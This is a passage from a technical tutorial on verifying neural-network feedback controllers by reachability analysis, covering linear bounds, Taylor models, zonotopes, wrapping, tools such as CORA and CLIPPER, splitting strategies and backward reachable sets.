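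The range for u is exact here, since the controller outputs −2 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1, so a tighter analysis of the network could not improve the result. All of the excess comes from pairing the state 1 with the command 2, which the controller never issues there. As Jafarpour and colleagues put it, substituting the network's full output range into the plant amounts to treating the controller as an adversary. Huang and colleagues make a similar criticism of NNV, a tool that joins separate analyses of network and plant. An output range does not show which state led to which command, so the analysis cannot track that dependence from one period to the next.

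### Linear bounds and the ReLU relaxation

Linear bounds keep this link by bounding the command with functions of the state. They start from a relaxation, a pair of straight lines that enclose a neuron's output over the range of its input. Suppose the input z of a ReLU neuron lies in [l, h]. If h ≤ 0 the output is 0, and if l ≥ 0 it is z, so neither case needs approximating. If l < 0 < h, the graph has a corner at zero:

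- Upper line: the graph is convex, so it lies below the chord that joins its endpoints (l, 0) and (h, h). Hence ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l).
- Lower line: for any slope α between 0 and 1, the line αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Hence ReLU(z) ≥ αz.

On [−1, 1] the upper line is z/2 + 1/2. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how CROWN, a widely used method, combines such lines across a network. It starts from the output and works backward. To bound the output from above, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. For the scalar controller this gives

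u ≤ −2·αx + 2·(−x/2 + 1/2) = −(1 + 2α)x + 1

and, with the lines exchanged, u ≥ −(1 + 2α)x − 1. Choosing α = 1/2 gives

−2x − 1 ≤ u ≤ −2x + 1

Substituting these bounds into the Euler step gives 0.9x − 0.1 ≤ xₖ₊₁ ≤ 0.9x + 0.1, so the next state lies in [−1, 1].

These bounds give a wider range for u than the interval result does. Over [−1, 1] they allow commands from −3 to 3, and a tool that passed only this range to the plant would obtain [−1.4, 1.4]. The improvement comes from substituting the formula for u into the plant before finding the largest and smallest values.

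The choice of α also matters. With α = 0 the next state lies in [−1.1, 1.1], and with α = 1 the result is [−0.9, 0.9], which is exact. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent. Over the 30 steps that make up 3 s, small differences in one step decide what the method can prove about the goal [−0.1, 0.1] and the unsafe region |x| ≥ 2:

| Method | Set after 1 step | Set after 30 steps | Avoid | Reach |
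|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | [−1.3, 1.3] | about [−2620, 2620] | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Linear bounds, α = 1/2 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | proved | inconclusive |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | [−0.9, 0.9] | about [−0.04, 0.04] | proved | proved |

In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the replacement layer by layer until only the state remains. It needs an input range [l, h] for every hidden neuron, which Li and colleagues recommend computing by running the same procedure on the layers before that neuron. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient and preserves dependencies between neurons. For example, in the network that computes |x|, the two upper lines add up to exactly 1, whereas intervals gave 2.

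The same approach works for other functions. Where the sine curve bends in only one direction, a chord bounds it on one side and a tangent on the other. Where the range includes an inflection point, bounding it takes two tangents. For a product xy with x ≥ a and y ≥ b, expanding (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0 gives the linear lower bound xy ≥ bx + ay − ab, and the other corners of the box give three more inequalities. These rules cover the unicycle's term x₄ cos x₃, so CROWN can bound a whole Euler step, including the plant, but the guarantee covers only the Euler model.

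*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) encloses activation functions with quadratic inequalities instead of straight lines and finds output bounds by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation.

### Taylor models

For a system described by a differential equation, reachability analysis must enclose the motion at every instant. A Taylor model does this with a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial and I is an interval called the remainder. The true value lies in p + I at every point of a given domain. The polynomial's variables are usually the initial state x₀ and the time τ since the step began.

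The scalar loop under sample-and-hold shows how to build one. Take Δ = 0.1 and suppose the analysis of the network has found the command −2x₀ exactly. The plant then follows x′ = x − 2x₀. Putting the constant x₀ in place of x on the right and integrating gives x₀(1 − τ). Putting this result in place of x and integrating again gives

p = x₀(1 − τ − τ²/2)

Each repetition adds a power of τ. A candidate for the remainder is I = [−0.0002, 0.0002]. Substituting p + I into the right-hand side and integrating once more changes p by at most 0.1³/6 + 0.1 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.00019. The result stays inside p + I, so by a fixed-point theorem the true solution does too. At the end of the period p equals 0.895x₀, so the state lies in [−0.8952, 0.8952]. The exact set is about [−0.8948, 0.8948].

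A box would keep only those two numbers, while the Taylor model also records that the trajectory from x₀ = 1 ends within 0.0002 of 0.895 and the one from x₀ = −1 ends near −0.895. If the network's command in the next period is also a polynomial in x₀, the tool can add the two polynomials, and opposing terms cancel as they do in the real loop.

Arithmetic on Taylor models makes the remainder grow. To multiply two of them, a tool multiplies the polynomials, drops the terms above a chosen degree and adds the range of those terms to the remainder. It also adds the product of each polynomial's range and the other model's remainder, and the product of the two remainders. Huang and colleagues warn that once the remainder becomes very large, the method is no better than interval analysis.

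Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) were early to combine Taylor-model flowpipes with a network controller. Sherlock, one of the first tools for network-controlled systems, fits a polynomial to the whole network from sampled inputs. According to Huang and colleagues, this kind of fitting does not scale beyond a few input dimensions, so later tools work through the network layer by layer.

### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

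A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of vectors called generators. Its points are the centre plus any combination of the generators in which each one has a factor between −1 and 1. In the plane this is a polygon that is symmetric about its centre. For the scalar loop, the bounds −2x ± 1 correspond to the zonotope

(x, u) = a·(1, −2) + b·(0, 1), with a and b in [−1, 1]

This is a slanted strip with half the area of the interval method's box [−1, 1] × [−2, 2]. It contains no point with state 1 and a positive command.

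Zonotopes have straight edges, while the true reachable sets of a nonlinear plant are often curved. Suppose a car starts at the origin and drives 1 unit in a straight line, with a heading anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 radians. Its possible end positions form an arc. The smallest box around the arc contains the point (1, 0.47), which is about 1.1 units from the origin, although the car has driven only 1 unit.

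A polynomial zonotope can follow the arc because it allows powers and products of the factors. If 0.5a is the heading, the end position is close to

(1 − 0.125a², 0.5a), with a in [−1, 1]

The error is at most 0.003 in the first coordinate and 0.021 in the second, and two further generators can cover it. In general, a polynomial zonotope is the set of points

c + Σᵢ mᵢ(a)·gᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ·hⱼ

where c is the centre, gᵢ and hⱼ are generators, and each mᵢ(a) is a product of powers of the factors a₁, a₂ and so on. Every factor lies between −1 and 1. The factors in a can appear in several terms, which is how the set keeps relations between variables. Each factor bⱼ appears only once and usually stands for an approximation error.

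Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models both keep a polynomial relation and add an error, but a Taylor model's error is a box, whereas a polynomial zonotope's error is itself a zonotope. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* credits this difference with preventing the rapid remainder growth seen in Taylor models. However, polynomial zonotopes get larger with each layer, because applying a quadratic function creates new generators for every pair of existing ones. After a few layers, a tool has to merge some generators.

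### Wrapping

Merging generators replaces a set with a simpler one that contains it. When this happens at every step, the excess can build up even if the plant amplifies nothing. This growth is called wrapping.

*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) illustrates the wrapping effect with a classical example by Moore. The equations x′ = y and y′ = −x rotate a square with sides of 0.1 without changing its size. If a method encloses the square in an axis-aligned box after each turn by an angle θ, the box's width grows by a factor of |cos θ| + |sin θ| each time. For 45 degrees the factor is √2, so the area doubles with each turn. After eight such turns the real square is back where it started, but the computed box is 1.6 wide and has 256 times the area. Shorter steps make the box grow even more: after sixteen turns of 22.5 degrees, it is 72 times as wide as the square.

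Wrapping can also hide stability. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) examines loops whose exact sets shrink to a point while interval computations diverge. For example, if each step of a loop turns the square by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%, the computed box grows by 27% each time. The box's growth depends on the absolute values of the update's coefficients, so positive and negative contributions that cancel in the real loop add up in the computation.

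The unicycle has a rotation of this kind in its position equations. Let the car have speed v and heading θ, with small errors δv and δθ. The errors in the rates of change of x₁ and x₂ are then approximately

- cos θ · δv − v sin θ · δθ
- sin θ · δv + v cos θ · δθ

This is the vector (δv, v·δθ) rotated by θ. A speed error spreads the possible positions along the direction of travel, and a heading error spreads them sideways. The position set is therefore slanted unless the car drives parallel to an axis. In the benchmark, the car's heading starts at about 120 degrees and ends near zero, so the slant keeps changing during the run.

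An axis-aligned box around this set adds corners that no trajectory reaches and discards the relation between heading and position. A car that has been heading slightly too far left is also too far to the left, but the box includes cars that head too far left from a position too far to the right. The reachable-set computation for the next period must then include these extra states.

Zonotopes avoid the problem in Moore's example because rotating the generators rotates the set exactly. But generators accumulate over time, so tools limit their number. A higher limit gives tighter sets but slows each later operation. *RAZeR* (2026), which studies generator reduction, shows that replacing the zonotope with a bounding box after every step brings wrapping back. Dividing the initial set also helps, and *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled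 Systems* (2023) uses it to counter the build-up of interval errors in closed loops.

### How the tools join network and plant

POLAR and CORA each use one set representation for the whole loop, which avoids converting sets between the network and the plant.

POLAR uses Taylor models. For each layer, it applies the weights to the incoming Taylor model, finds the input range of each neuron, replaces the activation function with a polynomial plus an error interval, and substitutes the Taylor model into that polynomial. A Taylor expansion does not work for ReLU at its corner, so POLAR also uses Bernstein polynomials, which combine the function's values at evenly spaced points and need only a continuous function. For ReLU, the Bernstein polynomial never falls below the function and the gap is largest at zero, so POLAR lowers the polynomial by half that gap. On [−1, 1], the degree-2 polynomial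 is (z + 1)²/4 and the gap at zero is 1/4, which leaves an error of ±1/8, compared with ±1/4 for two parallel lines around ReLU.

Wrapping can also occur inside the network, since every layer multiplies the remainder by a weight matrix. Enclosing each product in a box would add excess. POLAR instead stores the remainders symbolically and multiplies the matrices together before it computes a box. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting flowpipes contain the true state for every starting state, a stronger guarantee than containing the reachable set as a whole.

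CORA uses polynomial zonotopes and also approximates each neuron by a polynomial. One of its options for ReLU gives the same parabola, (z + 1)²/4, on [−1, 1]. In the scalar loop, the squared terms of the two neurons cancel because both depend on the same factor, leaving u = −2x with an error of at most 0.5. One Euler step then gives [−0.95, 0.95]. This is tighter than the [−1, 1] from the parallel lines, but linear bounds with α = 1 are tighter still.

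For sigmoid neurons, CORA can fit a parabola to ten sampled points. The fit alone doesn't guarantee accuracy, so CORA then bounds its error over the whole range, using the fact that the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. When CORA combines the state set with the command set, it keeps their common factors, which preserves the relation between the two sets for the plant analysis.

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it must convert between them in both directions every control period. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, explain that careless conversion loses dependencies each time and that the accumulated error "quickly renders the result useless". Their algorithm focuses on this conversion. A zonotope with 2n generators for n state variables can represent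 the linear part of a Taylor model plus a box for the remaining terms. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) says that an interface of this size reduces the loss. Its own method, for discrete-time loops, gives each source of uncertainty a symbol that is kept through both the network and the plant.

In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach's developers set the polynomial degree in the initial state to 1 wherever they reported it. The Taylor models could still follow curved motion in time, but the remainder had to cover any nonlinear dependence of the final state on the initial state.

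CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, computed with the Flow* library. Its developers have not published the full algorithm yet, but *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a closely related combination. That method forces the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so the bounds −2x ± 1, for example, become a Taylor model with polynomial −2x and remainder [−1, 1]. CROWN's backward pass often gives much tighter bounds than propagating linear Taylor models forward through the network, because it takes later layers into account when approximating each layer.

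Developers disagree about how well these designs work. Huang and colleagues introduced symbolic remainders to slow remainder growth, but *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* still lists rapid remainder growth as POLAR's weakness and lost dependencies as JuliaReach's. That paper presents a competing method, dates from 2022, and relies on running times from earlier publications, so it is weak evidence about the tools' current versions.

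### Requirements, and when to choose which tool

| Tool | Activation functions | Plant | Control timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (bounds alone) | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU and others | discrete-time formula made of supported operations | discrete steps |
| POLAR | any continuous function | differential equation, or a discrete-time rule | sample-and-hold, or discrete steps |
| CORA | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | linear or nonlinear differential equation | sample-and-hold |
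| JuliaReach | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | differential equation | sample-and-hold |
| CROWN-Reach | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh; also residual blocks and custom operators | differential equation | sample-and-hold |

Huang and colleagues also require the right-hand side of the differential equations to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that within any bounded region its value changes at most in proportion to the change in state. This condition guarantees a unique solution for each starting state and constant command. The quadrotor's equations satisfy it only while the pitch angle stays away from 90 degrees, where the tangent is undefined.

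Control timing can rule out a tool. For example, immrax can't be used with a digital controller. VerticalCAS switches between nine networks in discrete time, and CORA and JuliaReach needed special algorithms to handle it.

Interval methods, preferably with linear bounds for the network, are a sensible first choice when the plant has many state variables or the specification leaves a wide margin. Jafarpour and colleagues used this combination on a line of vehicles with up to 200 state variables. If the model is already in discrete time, α,β-CROWN can bound the controller and plant together, and it also works when the plant model is itself a neural network.

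CORA's polynomial zonotopes are the natural choice for a differential equation with a strongly curved reachable set. JuliaReach suits small initial sets, over which the loop behaves almost linearly. On the quadrotor, its developers obtained a proof only after shrinking each uncertain range to a hundredth of its original width. CROWN-Reach is the better candidate for large networks, and for problems that require dividing the initial set into many pieces, because its network analysis runs on GPUs. POLAR is useful when the activation function is continuous but other tools don't support it, and *POLAR-Express* (2023) presents a later tool in the same line.

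Making the choice still takes some experimentation. Sasaki and colleagues report that on the spacecraft-docking benchmark, CORA's reachable set "explodes over time" while the simulated trajectories appear stable. This happens even though the benchmark looks easier than the quadrotor, with a linear plant and a network of only two hidden layers.

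## Tightening an inconclusive result by splitting, symbolic bounds and exact encodings

A verification run either proves the property, refutes it with a violating trajectory, or does neither. The third result, "unknown" or "inconclusive", can mean that the bounds are too loose or that the property is false. Tighter bounds can lead to a proof only if the property is true, so it makes sense to look for a violation first.

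### Telling a loose bound from a false property

We can check two claims about the scalar loop with an Euler step of 0.1 and starting states in [−1, 1], that |x| is below 1.2 after one step and that it is below 0.85. Separate intervals give [−1.3, 1.3], so both claims are unknown. Simulating from x = 1 gives 0.9, which refutes the claim about 0.85. The claim about 1.2 is true, because the exact set is [−0.9, 0.9], but proving it takes a tighter method.

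α,β-CROWN follows the same order. Li and colleagues describe a search that starts from a large batch of candidate states and moves each one toward a violation by gradient descent. If the search finds nothing, the tool computes bounds once. If those are inconclusive, it starts splitting, and it searches for violations again inside each piece. It reports "unknown" when the time limit runs out. False specifications are common enough to justify the search. Sampled trajectories in *Closing the Loop* indicated that four of its twelve benchmark instances had specifications that do not hold.

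To confirm a violation found in simulation, an engineer can repeat the run with set-based analysis, as CORA does, fixing the disturbance to its simulated values. The sets usually stay narrow because they start from a single point. An avoid property is false if the set lies entirely inside the unsafe region at some moment, and a reach property is false if the sets stay clear of the goal at every moment up to the deadline.

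Even when no simulated run fails, the runs show how tight the bounds need to be. If the closest run passes 0.02 from an obstacle, a proof needs bounds that exceed the true set by less than 0.02 there.

### Splitting the initial set

Splitting divides the initial set into pieces and bounds each piece separately. In the scalar loop, after a split at 0, no neuron's input range crosses its corner. On [0, 1] the controller is exactly −2x, so linear bounds give the next state as 0.9x, in [0, 0.9]. The other half gives [−0.9, 0], and the union is the exact set [−0.9, 0.9]. With the same split, separate intervals improve only from [−1.3, 1.3] to [−1.1, 1.1], because they still pair states with commands that the controller never issues in those states.

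Splitting can also give the states in each piece a common arrival time, as it did for the point that moves left from [2, 4] to the goal [0, 1]. If that starting interval is cut only once, the cut has to be exactly at 3, because any other cut would leave a piece wider than the goal.

Obstacles can also make splitting necessary. To avoid the square in the navigation task, a state has to satisfy at least one of four inequalities: x₁ < 1, x₁ > 2, x₂ < 1 or x₂ > 2. α,β-CROWN proves this condition for a piece if one of the inequalities holds throughout the piece. If some trajectories pass above the square and others below it, no single inequality holds for all of them, so the piece has to be split to separate them.

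The number of pieces depends on the margin by which the property holds. Suppose separate intervals bound the scalar loop on pieces of width w. On the piece [1 − w, 1], the upper limit after one step is

1.1 − 0.2(1 − w) = 0.9 + 0.2w

Proving x ≤ 0.95 therefore takes eight pieces of width 0.25, and proving x ≤ 0.905 takes eighty. The claim x ≤ 0.9 is true but has no margin, so this method cannot prove it with any number of pieces. A piece that stays unproved after many splits may thus contain a violation or just have a very small margin.

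The number of runs grows much faster when more variables are split. Splitting each of the quadrotor's six uncertain dimensions into ten pieces takes a million runs. JuliaReach's proof is for ranges a hundredth as wide as the originals, and covering the full initial set with boxes of that size would take 10¹² runs, or more than 30,000 years at one second per run.

Tools reduce the computation by splitting only the pieces that fail. They also choose which side of the box to cut, and the simplest rule is to halve the longest. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each side's width by the size of that variable's coefficient in the linear bound, and to cut where the product is largest. For example, if the bound contains 1·x₁ + 10·x₃, and the box has width 0.05 in x₁ and 0.01 in x₃, the products are 0.05 and 0.1. This rule therefore cuts the heading x₃, although its range is narrower.

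A GPU can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. That helps a great deal in two or three dimensions, but in six dimensions it allows only about six pieces per dimension, since 6⁶ = 46,656. When splitting alone takes too much computation, the remaining options are to use a method that loses less precision at each step or to retrain the controller to be easier to verify.

### Keeping each state as a function of the initial state

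Step-by-step propagation computes an explicit set after every step and starts the next step using only that set. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) calls this the concrete approach. When the set is a box, every step loses the relations between variables. Symbolic propagation keeps each later state as a function of the initial state and computes an explicit set only at the end.

A cart whose velocity y reverses after every step shows the difference:

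- xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + yₖ
- yₖ₊₁ = −yₖ

Suppose each step adds y to x and then flips the sign of y, with x₀ and y₀ both in [−1, 1]. After one step, x₁ = x₀ + y₀, which lies in [−2, 2]. After two steps, x₂ = x₀ + y₀ − y₀ = x₀, which lies in [−1, 1] again. Concrete propagation with boxes does not keep the relation y₁ = −y₀, so it gives [−3, 3] for x₂. After ten steps it gives [−11, 11], while the symbolic formula is still x₁₀ = x₀. Splitting the range of y₀ into ten equal pieces tightens the concrete bound to [−2, 2], which is still looser than the [−1, 1] from a single symbolic run.

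This example is linear, so the symbolic formula is exact. With a network or a nonlinear plant in the loop, each nonlinear part needs bounds valid over some range. A concrete pass usually supplies that range, so a loose concrete pass also weakens the symbolic result. For a ReLU with inputs in [−1, 1], the linear upper bound is 0.5 too high at zero. If the concrete pass overestimates the range as [−3, 3], the bound is 1.5 too high there.

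Symbolic propagation also takes more computation as the horizon grows, because each step adds roughly the same number of constraints to the problem. Sidrane and colleagues therefore combine it with concrete propagation, which takes less. They might compute nine concrete sets, then compute a symbolic set for step 10 from an early concrete set, and continue from there. This removes most of the accumulated excess without unrolling the whole horizon at once.

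### Exact encodings of the network

Linear bounds replace a ReLU with a region around its graph. A mixed-integer linear program can represent the graph itself. Such a program consists of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values, here 0 or 1. For a neuron with input z in [l, h], where l < 0 < h, and output y, the constraints use one binary variable b:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
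- y ≤ z − l(1 − b)
- y ≤ h·b

If b = 1, the constraints force y = z and z ≥ 0. If b = 0, they force y = 0 and z ≤ 0. These are the two branches of the ReLU, so the encoding is exact. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no binary variable.

If b could take any value between 0 and 1, the largest possible y would be h(z − l)/(h − l), which is the upper line from the linear relaxation. Solvers typically start with this relaxation and then fix binary variables one at a time. In the scalar loop, fixing them has the same effect as splitting the state at 0, and the program's largest next state is exactly 0.9.

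The plant needs a different treatment because its sines and products are curved. Sidrane and colleagues turn the whole loop into a program in four steps:

1. Break each equation into simple operations with auxiliary variables. For example, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes v₁ = x², v₂ = log z, v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂ and v₄ = sin v₃.
2. Enclose each curved function of one variable between two chains of line segments, with chords on one side and tangents on the other.
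3. Repeat the constraints for every time step and add the network's constraints, so that each step's output is the next step's input.
4. Add the opposite of the property and run a solver. If no solution exists, the property holds.

The method places the segments to minimise the area between the chain and the function. For x² on [0, 1], one chord is up to 0.25 too high, two are up to 0.0625 too high and four are up to 0.016 too high. Extra segments tighten the bounds but create more cases for the solver. The method moves all bounds slightly outward so that rounding errors do not invalidate them.

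If the solver finds a solution, the violation may still be spurious, satisfying the approximate plant constraints although the real plant is safe. Simulating the real loop from the solution's starting state is a quick check. If the simulated run is safe, the first step where it departs from the solver's trajectory suggests where the bounds need more segments.

The program can test the property directly, without first computing a reachable set. This matters for the adaptive cruise control benchmark, where safety is a relation between the gap and the following car's speed, because the program keeps that relation while a box around the reachable states discards it. Sidrane and colleagues find that direct tests produce fewer spurious violations, but reachable sets remain practical over longer horizons.

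OVERT rewrites a product ab as exp(log a + log b), after shifting both factors to make them positive. For the unicycle's term x₄ cos x₃, this adds several curved functions, each with its own approximation error. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertPoly, which encloses the product as a single function of two variables. OvertPoly first bounds cos x₃ and x₄ separately and places these bounds on a common grid of points in the (x₃, x₄) plane. It then combines them into a lower and an upper value at each grid point, and connects these values with flat triangles to form a lower and an upper surface.

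The region between the two surfaces is a polyhedral enclosure. In Akinwande and colleagues' simplest example, both variables lie in [−5, 5] and the grid has only the four corners, each with bounds −5 and 5, so the enclosure is a cube. More grid points let the surfaces follow the cosine, and the bounds can become as tight as the user wants. The method covers plants whose equations add, subtract, multiply and divide trigonometric, exponential and logarithmic functions. On the unicycle it takes more than an hour, about a quarter of the time that the OVERT-based tool OVERTVerify needs.

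Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, call these methods combinatorial and describe them as more precise than propagation but much more demanding computationally. Each undecided neuron adds a binary variable, which in the worst case doubles the number of cases, so twenty of them give about a million. The unicycle network has 500 neurons, and unrolling it over all 50 periods could require up to 25,000 binary variables for the network alone. In practice, most neurons never change sign over a small set of states, which is why the unicycle is feasible. The airplane benchmark also has a ReLU network, but with twelve state variables and six control inputs, its encoding is too large for either OVERTVerify or OvertPoly.

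Networks with smooth activations can't be encoded exactly, because no finite number of line segments reproduces a sigmoid. OVERT can bound tanh with segments in a plant's equations, so neurons could conceivably be bounded in a similar way, but each would need several segments at every time step. In the comparison in *Closing the Loop*, neither tool supports sigmoid or tanh controllers. This excludes the quadrotor, whose controller has 192 sigmoid neurons.

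### CLIPPER

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues present in *Closing the Loop*, keeps OvertPoly's enclosures of the plant but drops the mixed-integer program. It instead uses the linear bounds and splitting familiar from α,β-CROWN. The idea is to apply them to the whole loop rather than to the network alone, in these steps:

1. Build a polyhedral enclosure for every nonlinear term of the plant.
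2. Relax each enclosure to a single flat surface below the term and another above it, a technique called BART.
3. Join the relaxed plant, the network and the disturbances into one graph per time step, and chain these graphs over the horizon.
4. Compute a box for each time step by concrete propagation and test the specification.
5. Where the test fails, compute symbolic bounds that reach back through the earlier steps.
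6. If the result is still inconclusive, split the problem and repeat the bounding on each part.

A one-dimensional example, x² on [−1, 1] with grid points −1, 0 and 1, shows how the relaxation in step 2 works. Chords give the upper values 1, 0 and 1, and tangents at the ends give the lower values 1, −1 and 1. BART chooses a slope for the lower line and shifts the line down until it is no higher than the lower value at any grid point. Since the enclosure's surface is straight between grid points, the line is then below the surface everywhere. The upper line works the same way. Any slope gives a sound bound, so BART can search for good slopes by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does for ReLU.

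With flat lines, the result is −1 ≤ x² ≤ 1. Cutting the range at 0 gives a much better fit on each half. On [0, 1], for example, the bounds become

2x − 1 ≤ x² ≤ x

At x = 0.5, the lines allow values from 0 to 0.5 instead of −1 to 1. For the unicycle's x₄ cos x₃ term, the lines become planes over a rectangle of headings and speeds.

With the joint graph in step 3, CROWN's backward pass can run from a late state through the plant and controller to the initial state. The effect of a command on the plant can then cancel against the state that produced it, even several steps later. The controller may use any activation that can be linearly bounded, including sigmoid and tanh.

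In step 4, the tool computes a lower and an upper bound on each state variable in every control period. For the unicycle, this means solving eight bounding problems per period and 400 over the horizon. The tool first tests the specification on the resulting boxes, which also provide the ranges for the symbolic bounds in step 5.

In step 6, CLIPPER can make two kinds of split. A neuron split divides the input range of one neuron, usually at zero for a ReLU, so that each part contains only one of the ReLU's branches. A state split divides the range of one state variable at one time step. At time step 0 this is the usual division of the initial set, but CLIPPER can also divide the state at a later time step, such as 15. Every plant term that uses that variable then gets a narrower range, and concrete propagation restarts from each part. CLIPPER uses gradients to estimate how much each possible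 split would improve the bound, and chooses the split with the largest estimated improvement.

A state split normally falls on a grid line of the enclosure. If the chosen value lies between grid lines, the tool extends each part to the nearest grid line, so the two parts may overlap. The overlap adds work but doesn't affect soundness, because every trajectory still belongs to at least one part.

Splitting a later state can also separate trajectories that start from the same state but experience different disturbances, which splitting the initial set cannot do. If the parts reach the goal at different steps, the combined result still proves that every trajectory reaches it. *Closing the Loop* uses a stricter definition, which requires all trajectories from the same starting state to arrive at the same step, and the combined result does not necessarily prove this.

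### CLIPPER's two ablations

Akinwande and colleagues report two ablations, one for the relaxation and one for the splits, each changing only one component of the method to measure what it contributes. The first compares BART with two alternatives that bound the speed and the cosine or sine separately and then combine the results. All three use 50 gradient steps and no splitting. The second compares splitting states at any step with splitting only the initial set, and both versions stop at 96 parts.

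| Test | Version | Time | Volume of the computed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation: unicycle at step 15 | BART | 12.4 s | 4.07 × 10⁻⁶ |
| | separate bounds from OVERT | 88.3 s | 1.23 × 10⁻⁶ |
| | separate bounds from CROWN | 88.0 s | 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Splits: unicycle at the end | any state | 107.9 s | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| | initial set only | 86.1 s | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Splits: attitude control at the end | any state | 2,619 s | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |
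| | initial set only | 2,272 s | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |

BART is about seven times as fast as the alternatives, but its set has about 3.3 times the volume. In four dimensions, that makes the sides about 35% longer on average. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the tool uses the saved time. BART would leave 76 seconds for splitting before the alternatives finished, but the ablation does not include a comparison at equal time.

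Splitting later states reduces the final volume by a factor of 1.4 on the unicycle and 1.7 on attitude control, but the average side becomes only about 8% shorter on both. The computation takes 25% and 15% longer, respectively. Both versions stop at the same number of parts, so the extra time could have gone towards splitting the initial set into more parts. On these two benchmarks, later splits give a smaller final volume for the same number of parts, but the results don't show which strategy is better for the same computation time.

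Neither ablation tests neuron splits. CLIPPER never split a neuron on the competition benchmarks, because most of the error came from the plant. In the first concrete pass on the unicycle, only 7 of the 500 neurons were undecided. For controllers of this size, CLIPPER's advantage over older methods thus comes from how it treats the plant and the later states. Its boxes are still a weakness on the unicycle, where wrapping makes it split more.

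### When cells stay unknown

Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) studied a car with a camera-based controller that has to stop before it reaches an obstacle. A network that generates images stands in for the camera. They divided distances up to 60 and speeds up to 30 into a grid of 10,000 cells, ran 5,000 simulations in each cell to find violations, and then tried to prove the remaining cells safe by unrolling up to three control steps. For one convolutional controller, 3,868 of the 10,000 cells were still unknown.

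Akinwande and colleagues applied three tests to these cells. The first uses only physics: the controller's braking command can never be negative, and drag slows the car at every step even without braking, so if the car would stop in time on drag alone, the cell is safe whatever the network does. For the other cells, CLIPPER computed concrete sets and, where those failed, symbolic bounds from the failing step back to the start.

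The three tests together settled 1,116 cells and left 2,752 unknown, about 28% of the grid. The image-based experiments took 120 GPU-hours. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining cells to need neuron splits, which CLIPPER's selection rule did not choose on this system either.

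## Working backward from the goal and the unsafe set

Forward methods compute where the trajectories from an initial set go. Backward methods start from the goal or the unsafe set and compute which states lead there under the given controller. The result does not depend on the initial set, so one backward computation can determine whether the property holds for many initial sets.

### Which way the approximation may err

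With Euler steps of 0.1, the scalar loop has the exact update x → 0.9x. Let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.5. A state is in the goal after k steps if |x| ≤ 0.5/0.9ᵏ, which is 0.94 for k = 6 and 1.05 for k = 7. The whole initial set, |x| ≤ 1, therefore takes seven steps to reach the goal. If every state with |x| ≥ 2 is unsafe, a state leads there in k steps if |x| ≥ 2/0.9ᵏ. This bound starts at 2 and increases with k, so no trajectory from the initial set becomes unsafe.

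For most loops, a tool can only approximate these sets. To prove the reach part of the specification, it must show that the initial set lies inside the goal's backward set. If the tool made that backward set 5% too wide at every step, it would report success after 5 steps, when the trajectory from 1 is still at 0.59, outside the goal. Making the set 5% too narrow would keep the proof valid, but the proof would need 13 steps instead of 7. The tool should therefore under-approximate the goal's backward set.

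To prove the avoid half, the tool has to show that the initial set does not overlap the backward set of the unsafe set. With the controller off, x → 1.1x, so states with |x| ≥ 0.93 are unsafe after 8 steps. These include part of the initial set. A tool that placed this boundary 5% too far out at every step would put it at 1.38 and wrongly report the initial set as safe. The tool therefore needs to over-approximate the backward set of the unsafe set.

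Suppose a disturbance can shift each next state of the loop x → 0.9x by up to 0.02. From |x| ≤ 0.533, the loop enters the goal in one step under every disturbance. Akinwande and colleagues call this the must-reachable set. From |x| ≤ 0.578, it enters the goal under at least one disturbance, and they call this the may-reachable set. A reach proof needs the must-reachable set of the goal, and an avoid proof needs the may-reachable set of the unsafe set. Their paper *A New Strategy* used the "must" definition for both, which for the unsafe set leaves out states from which only some disturbances cause a crash. *The FABRIC Strategy*, published two months later, separates the two definitions.

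### Why a network is hard to run backward

Running the loop forward from a single state is simple. The network computes the command, and the plant model gives the next state. Going backward, the tool is given the next state, but the command depends on the earlier state, which is unknown. The tool has to find every state from which the network's command leads to the target.

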